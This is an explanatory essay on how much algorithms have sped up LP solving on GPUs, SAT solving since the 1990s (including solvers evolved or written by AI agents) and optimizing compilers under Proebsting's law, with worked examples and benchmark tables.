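An error of 10⁻⁴ is harmless for the workshop, whose plan could exceed its limits by about 0.003 of a van place or an hour. In a large model, however, a single constraint can be badly violated, because the solver compares the combined violation of all constraints with the size of all the limits together. Small violations can also have a large effect on the objective. Applegate and colleagues give the example of an LP for scheduling power stations in Ireland. SCS, another first-order solver, stopped after 40 seconds at its default tolerance of 10⁻⁴, with an objective value more than 13% away from the optimum. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it did not finish within an hour.

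At a loose tolerance, a solver can report an optimal solution to a problem that has none. *H-PDLP* includes a test on 334 LPs that are infeasible or unbounded. Without presolve and at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the solver reported an optimal solution for 41 of them. At 10⁻⁸ it did so for only three and correctly classified 326, compared with 332 for Gurobi's dual simplex code.

Like barrier methods, PDHG needs a crossover to reach an exact corner, and the crossover gains little from a GPU. Lu and Yang switched crossover off in their comparison with Gurobi's barrier code, as did *H-PDLP*, so neither set of times includes it. Crossover matters most for MIP solvers, which restart from a basis at each node. A GPU can speed up the first LP of a MIP, but the thousands of short dual simplex runs that follow are poorly suited to one.

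### How much of the gain is algorithmic

For PDLP, the measured algorithmic speedup depends heavily on which machine runs both programs. Lu and Yang's results for the 20 largest LPs, at 10⁻⁴ and without presolve, fill three of the four cells:

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi barrier | 416 s | not available |
| PDLP | 736 s | 111 s |

The total speedup is 416/111, or 3.7. Switching from barrier to PDLP on the CPU makes solving slower, with a speedup factor of 0.57, and moving PDLP to the GPU then makes it 6.6 times faster. Measured in this order, hardware accounts for more than the whole gain. But if the GPU would not have sped up the barrier code at all, adding it first would have gained nothing, and the full factor of 3.7 would be attributed to the new method.

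We can make a rough guess at the empty cell from later work. NVIDIA built a barrier method for GPUs and reports that it is, on average, more than twice as fast as a popular commercial CPU solver on large LPs. If Gurobi's barrier code could have run twice as fast on a GPU, the algorithmic speedup there would be about 1.9. On this evidence, the speedup factor for the same change of method could be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7, and a figure near 2 is the most plausible for someone who already owns a GPU.

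Vendors' advertised speedups usually combine gains from algorithms and hardware, or measure only hardware. NVIDIA states that cuOpt solves large LPs 70 times faster on average than a CPU version of PDLP. Since both programs use the same family of methods, most of that speedup presumably comes from the chip. It is also a poor measure of the gain for users, who could have run a barrier code instead. NVIDIA's claim of "over 5,000x" compared with CPU-based solvers is even less useful as a guide to the average speedup.

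Progress within the new method is easier to measure, because two of the tests used the same model of GPU. On the 383 LPs, without presolve and at 10⁻⁸, the mean time fell from 32.4 seconds for cuPDLP.jl in 2023 to 5.6 seconds for H-PDLP in 2026. This is a 5.8-fold speedup in about three years, or roughly 80% a year, compared with 12% a year for LP as a whole between 2001 and 2020. Some of the speedup came from careful programming; Gurobi says of its own work on GPUs that performance "hinges on every implementation detail". cuPDLP.jl was also a prototype that did worse than Gurobi's barrier code at this tolerance, so much of the improvement went into catching up with barrier, and the best time available to users who could choose either method fell by much less.

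## SAT solvers since 1992

Researchers have measured all four combinations of old and new software and hardware for SAT, whereas one is still unmeasured for LP on graphics processors. In another experiment, researchers repaired most of the solvers that had won SAT contests since the first one in 1992 and reran them on identical computers. Both experiments found large gains from better software, but their results suggest different amounts of improvement after the mid-2000s.

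### Backtracking and clause learning

Early SAT solvers searched by backtracking, a method from the early 1960s. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the guess forces, and continues with the next variable. If it reaches a contradiction, it undoes its latest guess. Take this formula with five variables:

1. (not a or d or e)
2. (not a or d or not e)
3. (not a or not d or e)
4. (not a or not d or not e)
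5. (a or b)
6. (a or c)

Suppose the solver guesses in alphabetical order and tries true first. Setting a, b and c to true forces nothing. Once d is also true, clause 3 requires e to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. The solver goes back and makes d false, but clauses 1 and 2 then contradict each other in the same way. It then changes c, and later b, and reaches the same two dead ends each time, although neither variable appears in clauses 1 to 4. It sets a to false only after eight dead ends. That forces b and c to be true, which satisfies the formula.

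A clause-learning (CDCL) solver works out the reason for each dead end. At the first one, clauses 3 and 4 together rule out a and d both being true, whatever the values of b and c. The solver adds this as a new clause:

7. (not a or not d)

It then jumps back to the point just after it set a to true, because clause 7 already forces d to be false there. Clauses 1 and 2 clash again, and combining them with clause 7 gives:

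8. (not a)

The solver has now proved that a must be false, after two dead ends instead of eight. If 20 irrelevant variables came between a and d, backtracking would hit about two million dead ends, while clause learning would still hit two.

When a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver eventually learns a clause with no literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The list of learned clauses is the proof that contest organizers check.

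One known weakness of clause learning, noted in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), is its handling of parity constraints, which require an odd or even number of variables to be true. Clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for these constraints, while Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time.

### Speeding up the search

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in the mid-1990s in a solver called Grasp. Chaff, released in 2001, made the method much faster. A SAT solver spends most of its time working out what each guess forces, and Chaff reduced that work with watched literals. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its literals are false, so the solver needs to watch only two literals in each clause. In the clause "not a or d or e", it might watch d and e. Setting a to true makes "not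 a" false, but the solver can ignore the clause because it isn't watching that literal. If d then becomes false, the solver looks for another literal to watch, finds none, and sets e to true. In a clause with 100 literals, watching only two lets the solver skip most of the checks.

Chaff also introduced a faster rule for choosing the next variable. Grasp's rule was to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation at every step. Chaff instead gives each variable an activity score, raises the scores of variables in newly learned clauses, and gradually reduces older scores. In the example, the first dead end raises the scores of a and d, so the solver leaves b and c for later.

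An unlucky early guess can leave a solver searching for hours in a region with no solution. Solvers therefore restart regularly, dropping their guesses but keeping the learned clauses and the scores. Rsat, which won in 2007, restarted very often and stored each variable's last value, so it could quickly return to a promising region. The 2016 winner alternated between frequent restarts, which suit unsatisfiable formulas, and rare ones, which suit satisfiable formulas.

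Learned clauses also accumulate and slow down every later step, so solvers delete most of them. Glucose, the winner in 2011 and 2012, counts how many separate guesses each clause connects and keeps the clauses with low counts, because they tend to be useful again. Clause 7, for example, connects two guesses, the ones for a and d.

### Simplifying the formula

SatELite, a preprocessor from 2005, eliminates variables before the search starts. To eliminate e from the example, it combines each clause that contains e with each clause that contains "not e". It drops two of the four combinations because they are always true, and replaces clauses 1 to 4 with the other two, (not a or d) and (not a or not d). Eliminating d in the same way leaves only (not a), so the solver can finish without guessing. Eliminating a variable can make a larger formula grow, so SatELite does it only if the formula stays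 small.

PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, was the first to repeat such simplifications during the search, which is called inprocessing. Repeating them helps because the search keeps producing new facts to simplify with. Once the solver has learned (not a), for example, it can delete clauses 1 to 4. Another technique, vivification, tests whether a clause would still hold with some of its literals removed. Since 2017, winning solvers have applied it to learned clauses too.

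Inprocessing takes time away from the search, and developers find it hard to decide when to run each technique and for how long. Kissat, the 2020 winner, has fewer simplification techniques than its predecessor CaDiCaL but runs them more aggressively. Both solvers also use local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses.

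### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old solvers on a new computer with new solvers on an old one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had a 2.6 GHz Xeon bought in 2019. The three old solvers were from 2003, and the three new ones were from 2016 and 2019. The solvers attempted 200 instances, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per run.

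| Instances solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2003 solver | 43 | 105 |
| Best modern solver | 105 | 188 |
| All three 2003 solvers together | 53 | 134 |
| All three modern solvers together | 124 | 198 |

The best solver on the better-software team and the best solver on the better-hardware team solve the same number of instances. If an instance counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers finishes it, the hardware team solves 134 and the software team solves 124.

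The tie probably understates software's contribution. The modern solver that scored 105 was Glucose from 2016, so it reflects 13 years of software progress, compared with 20 years for hardware. Modern solvers are also written for modern processors. MapleSAT, the 2019 winner, solved 187 instances on the new computer but only 72 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues also deliberately chose instances within reach of old solvers, which excluded many of the instances on which software has improved most.

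They also ran a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to illustrate different periods. Because one person wrote them all in the same style, they give a cleaner comparison of the methods themselves:

| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 6 | 6 |
| Clause learning | 30 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 36 | 111 |

Twenty years of better hardware did not enable the backtracking solver to solve any additional instances, as the small example would suggest. When the number of dead ends doubles with each irrelevant variable, a computer 20 times faster can handle only about four more such variables in the same time.

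In the first version of their experiment, Fichte and colleagues put Grasp and zChaff, a version of Chaff, on the hardware team and did not check the solvers' answers. Software won by 106 to 93. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called this experiment "bogus" in *The SAT Museum*. They found, for instance, that zChaff had declared an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable within 0.1 seconds. In the revised version, from February 2021, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers and left out solvers that made many mistakes, including zChaff, which gave nine wrong answers.

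The revision did not help the software team, because it also included Forklift, a 2003 solver missing from the first version. A new archive of old solvers had since made it available. Forklift's score of 105 on the new computer was enough to turn the software team's lead into a tie.

### The dispute over a breakthrough

Biere and colleagues built their museum to answer a claim that there had been "No major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for close to two decades. They attribute the claim to the two researchers who introduced clause learning, Sakallah (at a 2023 seminar) and Marques-Silva (in a 2019 talk).

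The museum is a collection of old solvers that still run. Most of the old solvers still had web pages, but the links to their code no longer worked and a few pages had vanished, so Biere and colleagues asked the developers for help, and some of them searched their old computers. They then wrote thousands of lines of patches so that the programs would compile and give correct answers. Every solver ran on the same type of processor, from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, give the results for contest instances from seven different years. Three of the sets show the overall pattern:

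| Solver | 2002 set (100 instances) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 61 | 159 | 147 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 205 |
| Kissat (2021) | 80 | 245 | 284 |

The number of solved instances rises in every column. Laurent Simon, who co-founded the modern contest series, had suggested that recent methods of selecting instances might favor recent solvers, so the older 2011 set is a useful check. The ranking on that set is the same, but the gain since 2006 is a little smaller, at 29% of the instances instead of 34%.

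Biere and colleagues see mostly slow yearly progress, with a jump every three to five years. They associate the first jump with the arrival of preprocessing, but judging by their counts, most of it seems to have come from MiniSat, whose developers had improved many details of clause learning at once. BerkMin, the best solver from 2003 in the collection, solved 77 of the 2022 instances and 69 of the 2021 instances. The 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 and 141, and that year's winner, which combined MiniSat with the preprocessor SatELite, solved 148 and 118. Biere and colleagues trace a later jump to local search, more aggressive variable elimination and a method of periodically resetting the stored values of variables.

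Some evidence also supports the sceptics. In the Time Leap Challenge, MiniSat's 2008 version solved 83 instances on the 1999 computer, compared with 43 for the best 2003 solver and 105 for Glucose. About two thirds of the software gain had therefore been made by 2008. The museum's counts also suggest faster early progress. On the 2022 instances, the number solved rose by 143 in the seven years from Chaff to MiniSat's 2008 version, and by 94 in the next thirteen years.

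Progress has been less consistent for programs that call a SAT solver many times as part of a larger task. In a 2021 study cited by the museum paper, Marques-Silva and two colleagues tested contest winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. They found an improvement over MiniSat in only two families of instances. But CaDiCaL clearly beat MiniSat on another such task, finding variables that have the same value in every solution.

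The museum's curators acknowledge an interest in the outcome, because all of them have entered or organized the contests. But they published their solvers and data, and a rise from 147 to 284 solved instances is too large for that interest to explain. Solvers kept improving substantially after the mid-2000s. The sceptics still have a good case if "breakthrough" means a single new idea as important as clause learning, since the museum does not identify one. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around the millennium followed by continuous progress, which fits both sets of results.

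### What solved-instance counts say about speed

Kissat solved about 40 times as many of the 2022 instances as Grasp, but that does not mean it is 40 times faster. Suppose a new solver is ten times faster than an old one on every instance, and the time limit is 5,000 seconds. The new solver will also solve the instances that would have taken the old one between 5,000 and 50,000 seconds. One set of 400 instances might contain ten of these and another might contain 100, so the same speedup could look negligible or enormous depending on the set.

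The number of solved instances is also limited by the size of the test set. In the Time Leap Challenge, the three modern solvers together solved 198 of the 200 instances on the new computer, so that test left almost no room to measure further progress.

The contest's own score, PAR-2, does not solve the problem. On the 2022 instances, the museum's data give a score of about 9,840 seconds for Grasp and 3,560 for Kissat, a ratio of only 2.8. Grasp failed on 393 instances, and PAR-2 counts each failure as twice the time limit, or 10,000 seconds, however long Grasp would have needed. The true average speedup is certainly far larger, but it can't be calculated from these results.

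The tie in the Time Leap Challenge allows an estimate of the software speedup, because it compares software with hardware directly. The new computer's clock was 5.6 times as fast as the old one's. In the MIP experiments by Koch and colleagues, a computer with a similar advantage in clock speed was about 20 times faster overall. If the same holds here, software progress between 2003 and 2016 made SAT solvers about 20 times faster, or 26% a year. That is close to the 22% a year for MIP between 2001 and 2020, and well below the 41% a year implied by the two-year doubling time assumed for SAT in later work on research effort. The estimate is crude, partly because the two teams may not have solved the same 105 instances.

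### How the choice of instances decides the winner

Over short periods, the choice of test set can matter more than the progress itself. Here the 2022 winner, a variant of Kissat, meets the 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, on all seven of the museum's sets:

| Instances from | 2022 winner | 2023 winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80 | 79 |
| 2011 | 249 | 235 |
| 2019 | 256 | 247 |
| 2020 | 277 | 254 |
| 2021 | 290 | 274 |
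| 2022 | 281 | 272 |
| 2023 | 232 | 285 |

The newer solver, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solves 53 more of the instances from its own year than the older one does, but fewer of those from every other year. SBVA-CaDiCaL adds new variables to a formula when doing so makes the formula shorter. This helps it solve certain hard combinatorial puzzles. Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted instances that suited such techniques. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 instances, more than any of the three winners from 2020 to 2022.

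Contestants also have some influence over the test set, because they must supply new instances. For 2026, the SAT Competition required 20 from each team in the main track. At least ten had to be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial and hopeless instances, but it fills a good part of the set with problems that gave an old solver some trouble and that at least one new solver could handle. Comparing MiniSat with modern solvers on such a set will therefore tend to exaggerate the progress since MiniSat.

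The gains between 2006 and 2021 are too large to be due to these biases alone, since they appear on instances from 2002 as well as 2022. Solving ten or twenty more instances than the previous year's winner is much weaker evidence of progress.

### The contests from 2024 to 2026

According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat came first in the 2024 main track on satisfiable instances, on unsatisfiable instances and overall, far ahead of the other entrants. Zucker, in *SAT Solver Etudes I*, quotes Biere's list of the solver's core techniques. They include congruence closure, which finds variables that must be equal because they have the same definition, as well as vivification and the addition of new variables, a technique used by the previous year's winner.

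In 2025 the top three solvers were all variants of Kissat. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, report that AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of 400 instances, followed by the Freiburg team's own Kissat with 321 and Kissat-VSA with 317. The winner solved more satisfiable instances than the Freiburg version, 173 to 163, but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

The 2026 winner, too, was built on Kissat. It added Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, for example, the solver can skip half of the cases. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by a research group that took part, gives these results:

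| Track | Processor cores | Time limit | Instances solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

Both the instances and the computers had changed, so the drop from 327 to 276 in the main track does not mean that solvers got worse. Comparing the tracks is more useful. The parallel winner could use up to 6.4 times as much processor time per instance as the main-track winner, and solved 24 more instances. The cloud entry could use five times as much as the parallel winner, and solved one more instance than it did. The cloud entry had to finish much sooner, so the extra cores were still valuable to a user who needed answers quickly, but they hardly extended the range of solvable problems.

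The record since 2020 depends heavily on one code base, Kissat. Like the leading MIP solvers, it is the work of a few specialists, and most other successful teams now modify it. This shared base makes new ideas easy to try and gives AI systems a strong program to start from.

### Solvers improved by AI agents

Green and colleagues list the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, among the solvers that researchers optimized with language models. In other early projects, a model rewrote only selected parts of a solver. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, which generates search rules for a particular set of problems.

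NVIDIA's SATLUTION gave AI agents control over a whole solver. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 contest. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new version had to pass tests of its answers and proofs before it ran on all 400 instances from 2024 on a cluster of 800 machines. The agents used the results to plan the next cycle.

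Progress was fast in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents could combine the strengths of the five original solvers, and slower after that. The evolved solver overtook the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances after about 50 cycles, and the project ended after 70. The language models that wrote the code cost $1,938, and Yu and colleagues estimate that the computing to test it cost $9,000 to $13,500.

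The gain held up on instances that the agents had not used. Yu and colleagues ran the evolved solvers and the two best contest entries on the 2025 instances:

| Solver | Solved, 2025 instances |
|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION solver | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (contest winner) | 334 |
| Kissat (second place) | 331 |

All the counts come from NVIDIA's cluster, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The cluster was faster than the contest's computers, so the two contest entries did better here than in the official results. But Yu and colleagues reported their three best solvers, which solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, and if they chose these by their 2025 results, the lead is slightly overstated. They also describe the contest winners as human-designed, which isn't quite right for AE-Kissat-MAB, so the lead of 16 over Kissat is a cleaner comparison with human work. In the museum's data for the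 2022 instances, the winners' count rose by about 11 a year between 2014 and 2021, so SATLUTION's lead equals perhaps a year or two of ordinary progress.

SATLUTION was also less autonomous than the title suggests. Yu and colleagues wrote the testing system and the initial rules by hand. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven cycles failed and eight made the solver much slower. The agents were good at programming but lacked ideas specific to SAT, so in the later stages the researchers chose the general direction and the agents implemented it. The researchers also had to help with memory errors and wrong answers.

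A year later, Green and colleagues asked agents to write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas, such as those from a particular verification tool. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and could test their code on 80% of a family's instances, while the researchers kept the other 20% for evaluation. Each solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average, or about $7,000 for all 189 families.

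Many of these specialized solvers don't use the usual SAT methods. One recognizes formulas that encode the problem of placing a number of rooks on a chessboard so that none attack each other. If there are more rooks than rows, it immediately reports that no solution exists. A general clause-learning solver works only with true/false variables and would have to search.

Green and colleagues compared each specialist with the best of four past contest winners for that family. The specialists were 12 times faster on average, or 5 times faster counting the time to check their answers. They matched or beat the best earlier solver on 64% of the families, and the older, general programs were still better on the rest. If a separate, verified program confirms every answer, nobody has to trust the code that an AI system wrote. But producing the proofs for this check can be difficult for agents. The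 agent in *LLM2SMT* (2026), which built a solver for a related kind of logic, needed significant human help to produce them.

A fivefold speedup equals about seven years of progress at the 26% annual rate estimated above. But it applies to users who keep solving similar formulas, as many engineering companies do, and a specialized solver may be useless for anything else. Some evidence suggests the approach can work more broadly. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialized solvers into one general solver, which won the "SAT track" of the 2026 contest. That track is presumably the ranking for satisfiable instances, since the Kissat and Satsuma combination won the main track overall.

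## Compiler optimization and Proebsting's law

Better algorithms have made MIP and SAT solvers somewhat more than 20% faster a year. Optimizing compilers have improved much more slowly. When researchers compile the same program with an old and a new compiler and run both versions on one machine, they usually find a speedup of 1% to 4% a year. Proebsting's law, the best-known estimate of compiler progress, implies about 3.9% a year, but it is based on a weaker test.

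### One loop through an optimizing compiler

This piece of C code converts the lengths of n projects from weeks to hours and adds a fixed delay of a × b hours to each:

```
int hours(int weeks, int days, int extra) {
    return weeks * (days * 24) + extra;
}

for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = hours(in[i], 7, a * b);
```

As written, the loop does three multiplications per project. An optimizing compiler can reduce that in stages:

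| Stage | Loop body | Multiply instructions for 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| As written | out[i] = hours(in[i], 7, a × b) | 3,000 |
| Inlining | out[i] = in[i] × (7 × 24) + a × b | 3,000 |
| Constant folding | out[i] = in[i] × 168 + a × b | 2,000 |
| Moving a × b out of the loop | out[i] = in[i] × 168 + t | 1,001 |
| Vectorization | the same, for eight projects at once | 126 |

Inlining replaces a function call with the body of the function. Here it saves 1,000 calls, each of which has to pass three values, jump to the function and jump back. It also brings the 7 and the 24 together, so the compiler can multiply them in advance, an optimization called constant folding. But copying a function to many places can make the program larger. Finding the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, *Magellan*, 2026), so compilers rely on rules of thumb.

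The product a × b is the same for every project, so the compiler can calculate it once before the loop starts and store it in a new variable, t.

Register allocation reduces memory accesses but leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. A processor has a few registers, storage slots that it can read much faster than memory. Without optimization, a compiler typically keeps every variable in memory, so the program reads i, n and t again on every pass through the loop. With good register allocation, the loop uses memory only to read in[i] and write out[i].

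Vectorization uses instructions that perform the same operation on several numbers at once. With eight numbers per instruction, the loop needs 125 rounds instead of 1,000. But vectorization is only safe if the two lists don't overlap in memory. If out[0] were stored in the same place as in[1], the original loop would change in[1] before reading it, and processing eight projects at once would give different results. The compiler has to prove the lists don't overlap or add a check that runs before the loop.

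The final version has 24 times fewer multiply instructions, but it will not be 24 times faster, because it still has to read and write the same amount of data.

### Proebsting's claim and Scott's test

In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, claimed that advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years, a play on Moore's law, which is often stated as a doubling every 18 months. He proposed testing the claim by compiling benchmark programs with and without optimization and comparing their running times. If the optimized programs are four times as fast after 36 years of optimization research, speed has doubled twice, or once every 18 years. Proebsting concluded that programming-language researchers should perhaps concentrate on making programmers more productive instead.

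Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the experiment on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with SPEC95, a standard set of benchmark programs. The integer programs, which include a compiler and a file compressor, mostly work with whole numbers and text. The floating-point programs do scientific calculations. Scott measured the unoptimized versions directly, but for the optimized versions used the manufacturer's published results for a nearly identical machine, assuming the manufacturer had chosen the best settings.

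| Programs | Smallest speedup | Average speedup | Largest speedup | Scott's yearly rate since 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 integer | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.8% |
| 9 floating-point | 3.5 | 8.1 | 17.3 | 4.9% |

Scott concluded that Proebsting's law was probably true and that the gains for ordinary programs were slightly smaller than it predicts. Counting from the mid-1960s instead of 1955 raises the rate of improvement for integer programs to 3.6% a year, still far below the 60% that Scott expected from hardware.

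The floating-point average of 8.1 depends heavily on two programs with speedups of about 17. The geometric mean of the nine speedups is 6.9. Scott also compiled the unoptimized floating-point programs with GNU Fortran rather than the manufacturer's compiler, so part of the ratio may reflect differences between the two compilers.

### Why the ratio is a poor measure of progress

Scott's ratio measures how much optimization speeds up the code from one modern compiler. Turning it into a rate of progress requires assuming that the first compilers produced code like that of a modern compiler with optimization switched off.

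Early compilers already did some optimization. According to Scott, sophisticated methods for translating expressions date from the late 1950s. Peephole optimization, which replaces short sequences of instructions with more efficient ones, had been published by 1965. If, for illustration, the compilers of 1965 already made programs twice as fast as unoptimized code, then only a factor of 3.3/2, or 1.65, of the 3.3-fold speedup from optimization would remain for the next 35 years, which is 1.4% a year.

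The ratio can also understate progress. When Scott switched optimization off, the manufacturer's C compiler still did peephole optimization and chose its instructions carefully. If the simplest compilers of the 1950s produced worse code than this compiler did with optimization off, the true gain since then is larger than a factor of 3.3.

A recent repeat of the experiment gives a smaller ratio. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) reports a test of 28 programs from SPEC's 2017 set with Clang, a free compiler for C and C++. Full optimization reduced the average number of processor cycles by a factor of only 2.44. Spread over the 70 years since 1955, that gain would imply a doubling every 54 years. The ratio depends on the programs, the processor and the unoptimized baseline, all of which have changed since Scott's test, so it is unlikely that the smaller ratio means compilers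 have got worse.

### Old and new compilers on one machine

A better experiment compiles the same source code with an old and a new compiler. Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*, did this with versions 2.7 (2010) and 11 (2020) of LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang. The code was meshoptimizer, Kapoulkine's own library for processing 3D models.

Proebsting's law predicts a speedup of 1.5 times over that period. At -O2, a common optimization setting, twelve algorithms ranged from 5% slower to 36% faster. The geometric mean of the speedups is 1.13, or about 1.2% a year. At that rate, a program's speed would take 60 years to double. Kapoulkine's own estimate was a doubling every 50 years. Compiling with the new version took 2.2 times as long at -O2 and 13% longer without optimization.

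Kapoulkine also compared optimization settings on three of the algorithms. With LLVM 11, the more aggressive -O3 changed their running times by about 2% or less compared with -O2. Switching from no optimization to -O2 made them 2.9 times faster on average, both with LLVM 2.7 in 2010 and with LLVM 11 in 2020. Proebsting's experiment would therefore not have shown the decade's progress, partly because the unoptimized code had also become faster.

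Kapoulkine spent only an evening on the test and warned readers not to take it too seriously. The library was already tuned by hand, so the compiler had less to improve. But some of LLVM's gain probably came from catching up with GCC. According to a 2010 message on GCC's mailing list, LLVM 2.7 was behind GCC 4.5 by 6–7% on integer programs and 13–17% on floating-point ones.

Several tests cover GCC. Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) analyzes GCC developer Vladimir Makarov's measurements of nine releases from 2003 to 2010, roughly a year apart. He ran an older set of SPEC benchmarks on one computer. On integer programs, speed rose by 0.6% per release for 32-bit code and 1.4% for 64-bit code. According to the analysis, the gains may be small because developers had already tuned GCC for these well-known benchmarks or had run out of major improvements.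 Another possible reason is that the standard settings leave out many of GCC's optimizations. In version 4.5, -O2 switched on only 91 of 174 options, and -O3 added seven.

*The importance of using a fresh version of GCC* (Makarov, 2014) compared GCC versions using close to the best settings available for each, including support for new processor instructions in GCC 4.8. The improvement from GCC 4.2 to GCC 4.8, released about six years later, was 10% for 64-bit integer programs and 21% for 64-bit floating-point programs.

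The most recent test, in *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, compares GCC 5 to 14 on one synthetic program, which a tool called BenchGen generated by repeatedly expanding a short set of rules. At -O3, the program's running time fell by 27% over nine years, a 1.37x speedup, while compilation time rose by 42%.

| Test | Compilers | Programs | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
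| Kapoulkine | LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 12 algorithms for 3D models | 1.13 | 1.2% |
| Shape of Code | GCC 3.2 to 4.5 | integer, 32-bit | – | about 0.6% |
| Shape of Code | GCC 4.0 to 4.5 | integer, 64-bit | – | about 1.4% |
| Makarov | GCC 4.2 to 4.8 | integer, 64-bit | 1.10 | 1.7% |
| Makarov | GCC 4.2 to 4.8 | floating-point, 64-bit | 1.21 | 3.2% |
| BenchGen | GCC 5 to 14 | one synthetic program | 1.37 | 3.6% |

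All of these rates are below the 3.9% of Proebsting's law. A few results for 32-bit floating-point code are higher. Makarov's figures imply 4.1% a year, and the Shape of Code analysis found 12% per release, though from only four programs and with a wide margin of error.

Differences in the source code may explain much of the spread. In a comment on *How does clang 2.7 hold up in 2021?*, an earlier version of Kapoulkine's post, Anton Ertl described comparing GCC from 1997 with GCC from 2015 on several versions of a small route-planning program. The newer compiler was clearly better on the simplest versions, but made little difference once a programmer had improved the code. BenchGen's program had no such tuning, while Kapoulkine's library had a great deal. Most software is probably between the two, so 1% to 4% a year is a reasonable range.

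### Why compilers gain less than solvers

Falling returns to research may explain part of the difference between compilers and solvers, but compilers also work under tighter limits.

The most important limit is that a compiler has to keep the programmer's algorithm. Tratt, in *What Challenges and Trade-Offs do Optimising Compilers Face?*, gives the example of bubble sort. Bubble sort needs up to 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while merge sort needs about 20 million. Tratt knows of no compiler that will replace bubble sort with merge sort. Bubble sort has many variations, which makes it hard to recognize, and a compiler can't determine whether the programmer chose it because it needs almost no extra memory.

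Even if the compiler made every comparison five times faster, bubble sort would still take about 5,000 times as long as merge sort on a million items, and the gap would grow with longer lists. Most compiler optimizations speed up a program by a constant factor like this. Doubling the number of projects, for example, doubles the project loop's running time both before and after optimization. But better MIP methods save the most time on the hardest problems.

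Programmers can still find large speedups that compilers miss. In a comment on Regehr's *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, Ertl reported that techniques from a 1982 book made the route-planning program 2.7 times faster than the original compiled with GCC 5.2 at -O3. Rewriting it in assembly language, which gives direct control over the processor's instructions, made it twice as fast again.

A compiler also has to finish quickly, because programmers recompile constantly, often after small changes. Tratt doubts that they would accept a tenfold increase in compile time for a 5% faster program. A MIP solver, by contrast, can spend an extra minute on presolve if that saves an hour of search in the same run.

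A compiler has limited time to optimize a program and normally has to guess which parts matter most. Profile-guided optimization replaces the guess with data from a trial run. Tratt cites improvements of about 10% for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. In the BenchGen tests, profiles often made programs twice as fast when later runs resembled the trial run. The benefit disappeared as later runs differed more from the trial run, and one program became slower than it would have been without a profile.

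The order of optimizations also matters, because one can create or destroy opportunities for another, and there are too many possible orders to try them all on every program. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) describes a systematic search over optimization phases that produced code more than 20% faster than LLVM's at -O3 and more than 30% faster than GCC's. At the ordinary rate of 1% to 4% a year, a 20% gain would take 5 to 18 years, so today's compilers are clearly not at their limit. The gain is still modest compared with what a better algorithm can achieve.

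Nobody knows how much faster a typical program could become. A comment on the blog Computational Complexity mentions the "full employment theorem" for compiler writers. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so no compiler can find the best version of every program. This means compilers can always be improved, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

### The case for optimizing compilers

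In 2015 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein gave a talk titled "The death of optimizing compilers". He argued that programs increasingly spend their time in a few critical loops, which experts can optimize better by hand, while the speed of the remaining code hardly matters. Regehr, a compiler researcher, replied that such experts are scarce and expensive and that hand-optimized code costs more to maintain. Some large systems also don't spend their time in a few loops. Svilen Kanev, whose team at Google measured programs across the company's computers, commented that their running time was spread over many functions. A compiler that speeds up everything by 1% is very useful for such systems, because they have no single critical loop to rewrite.

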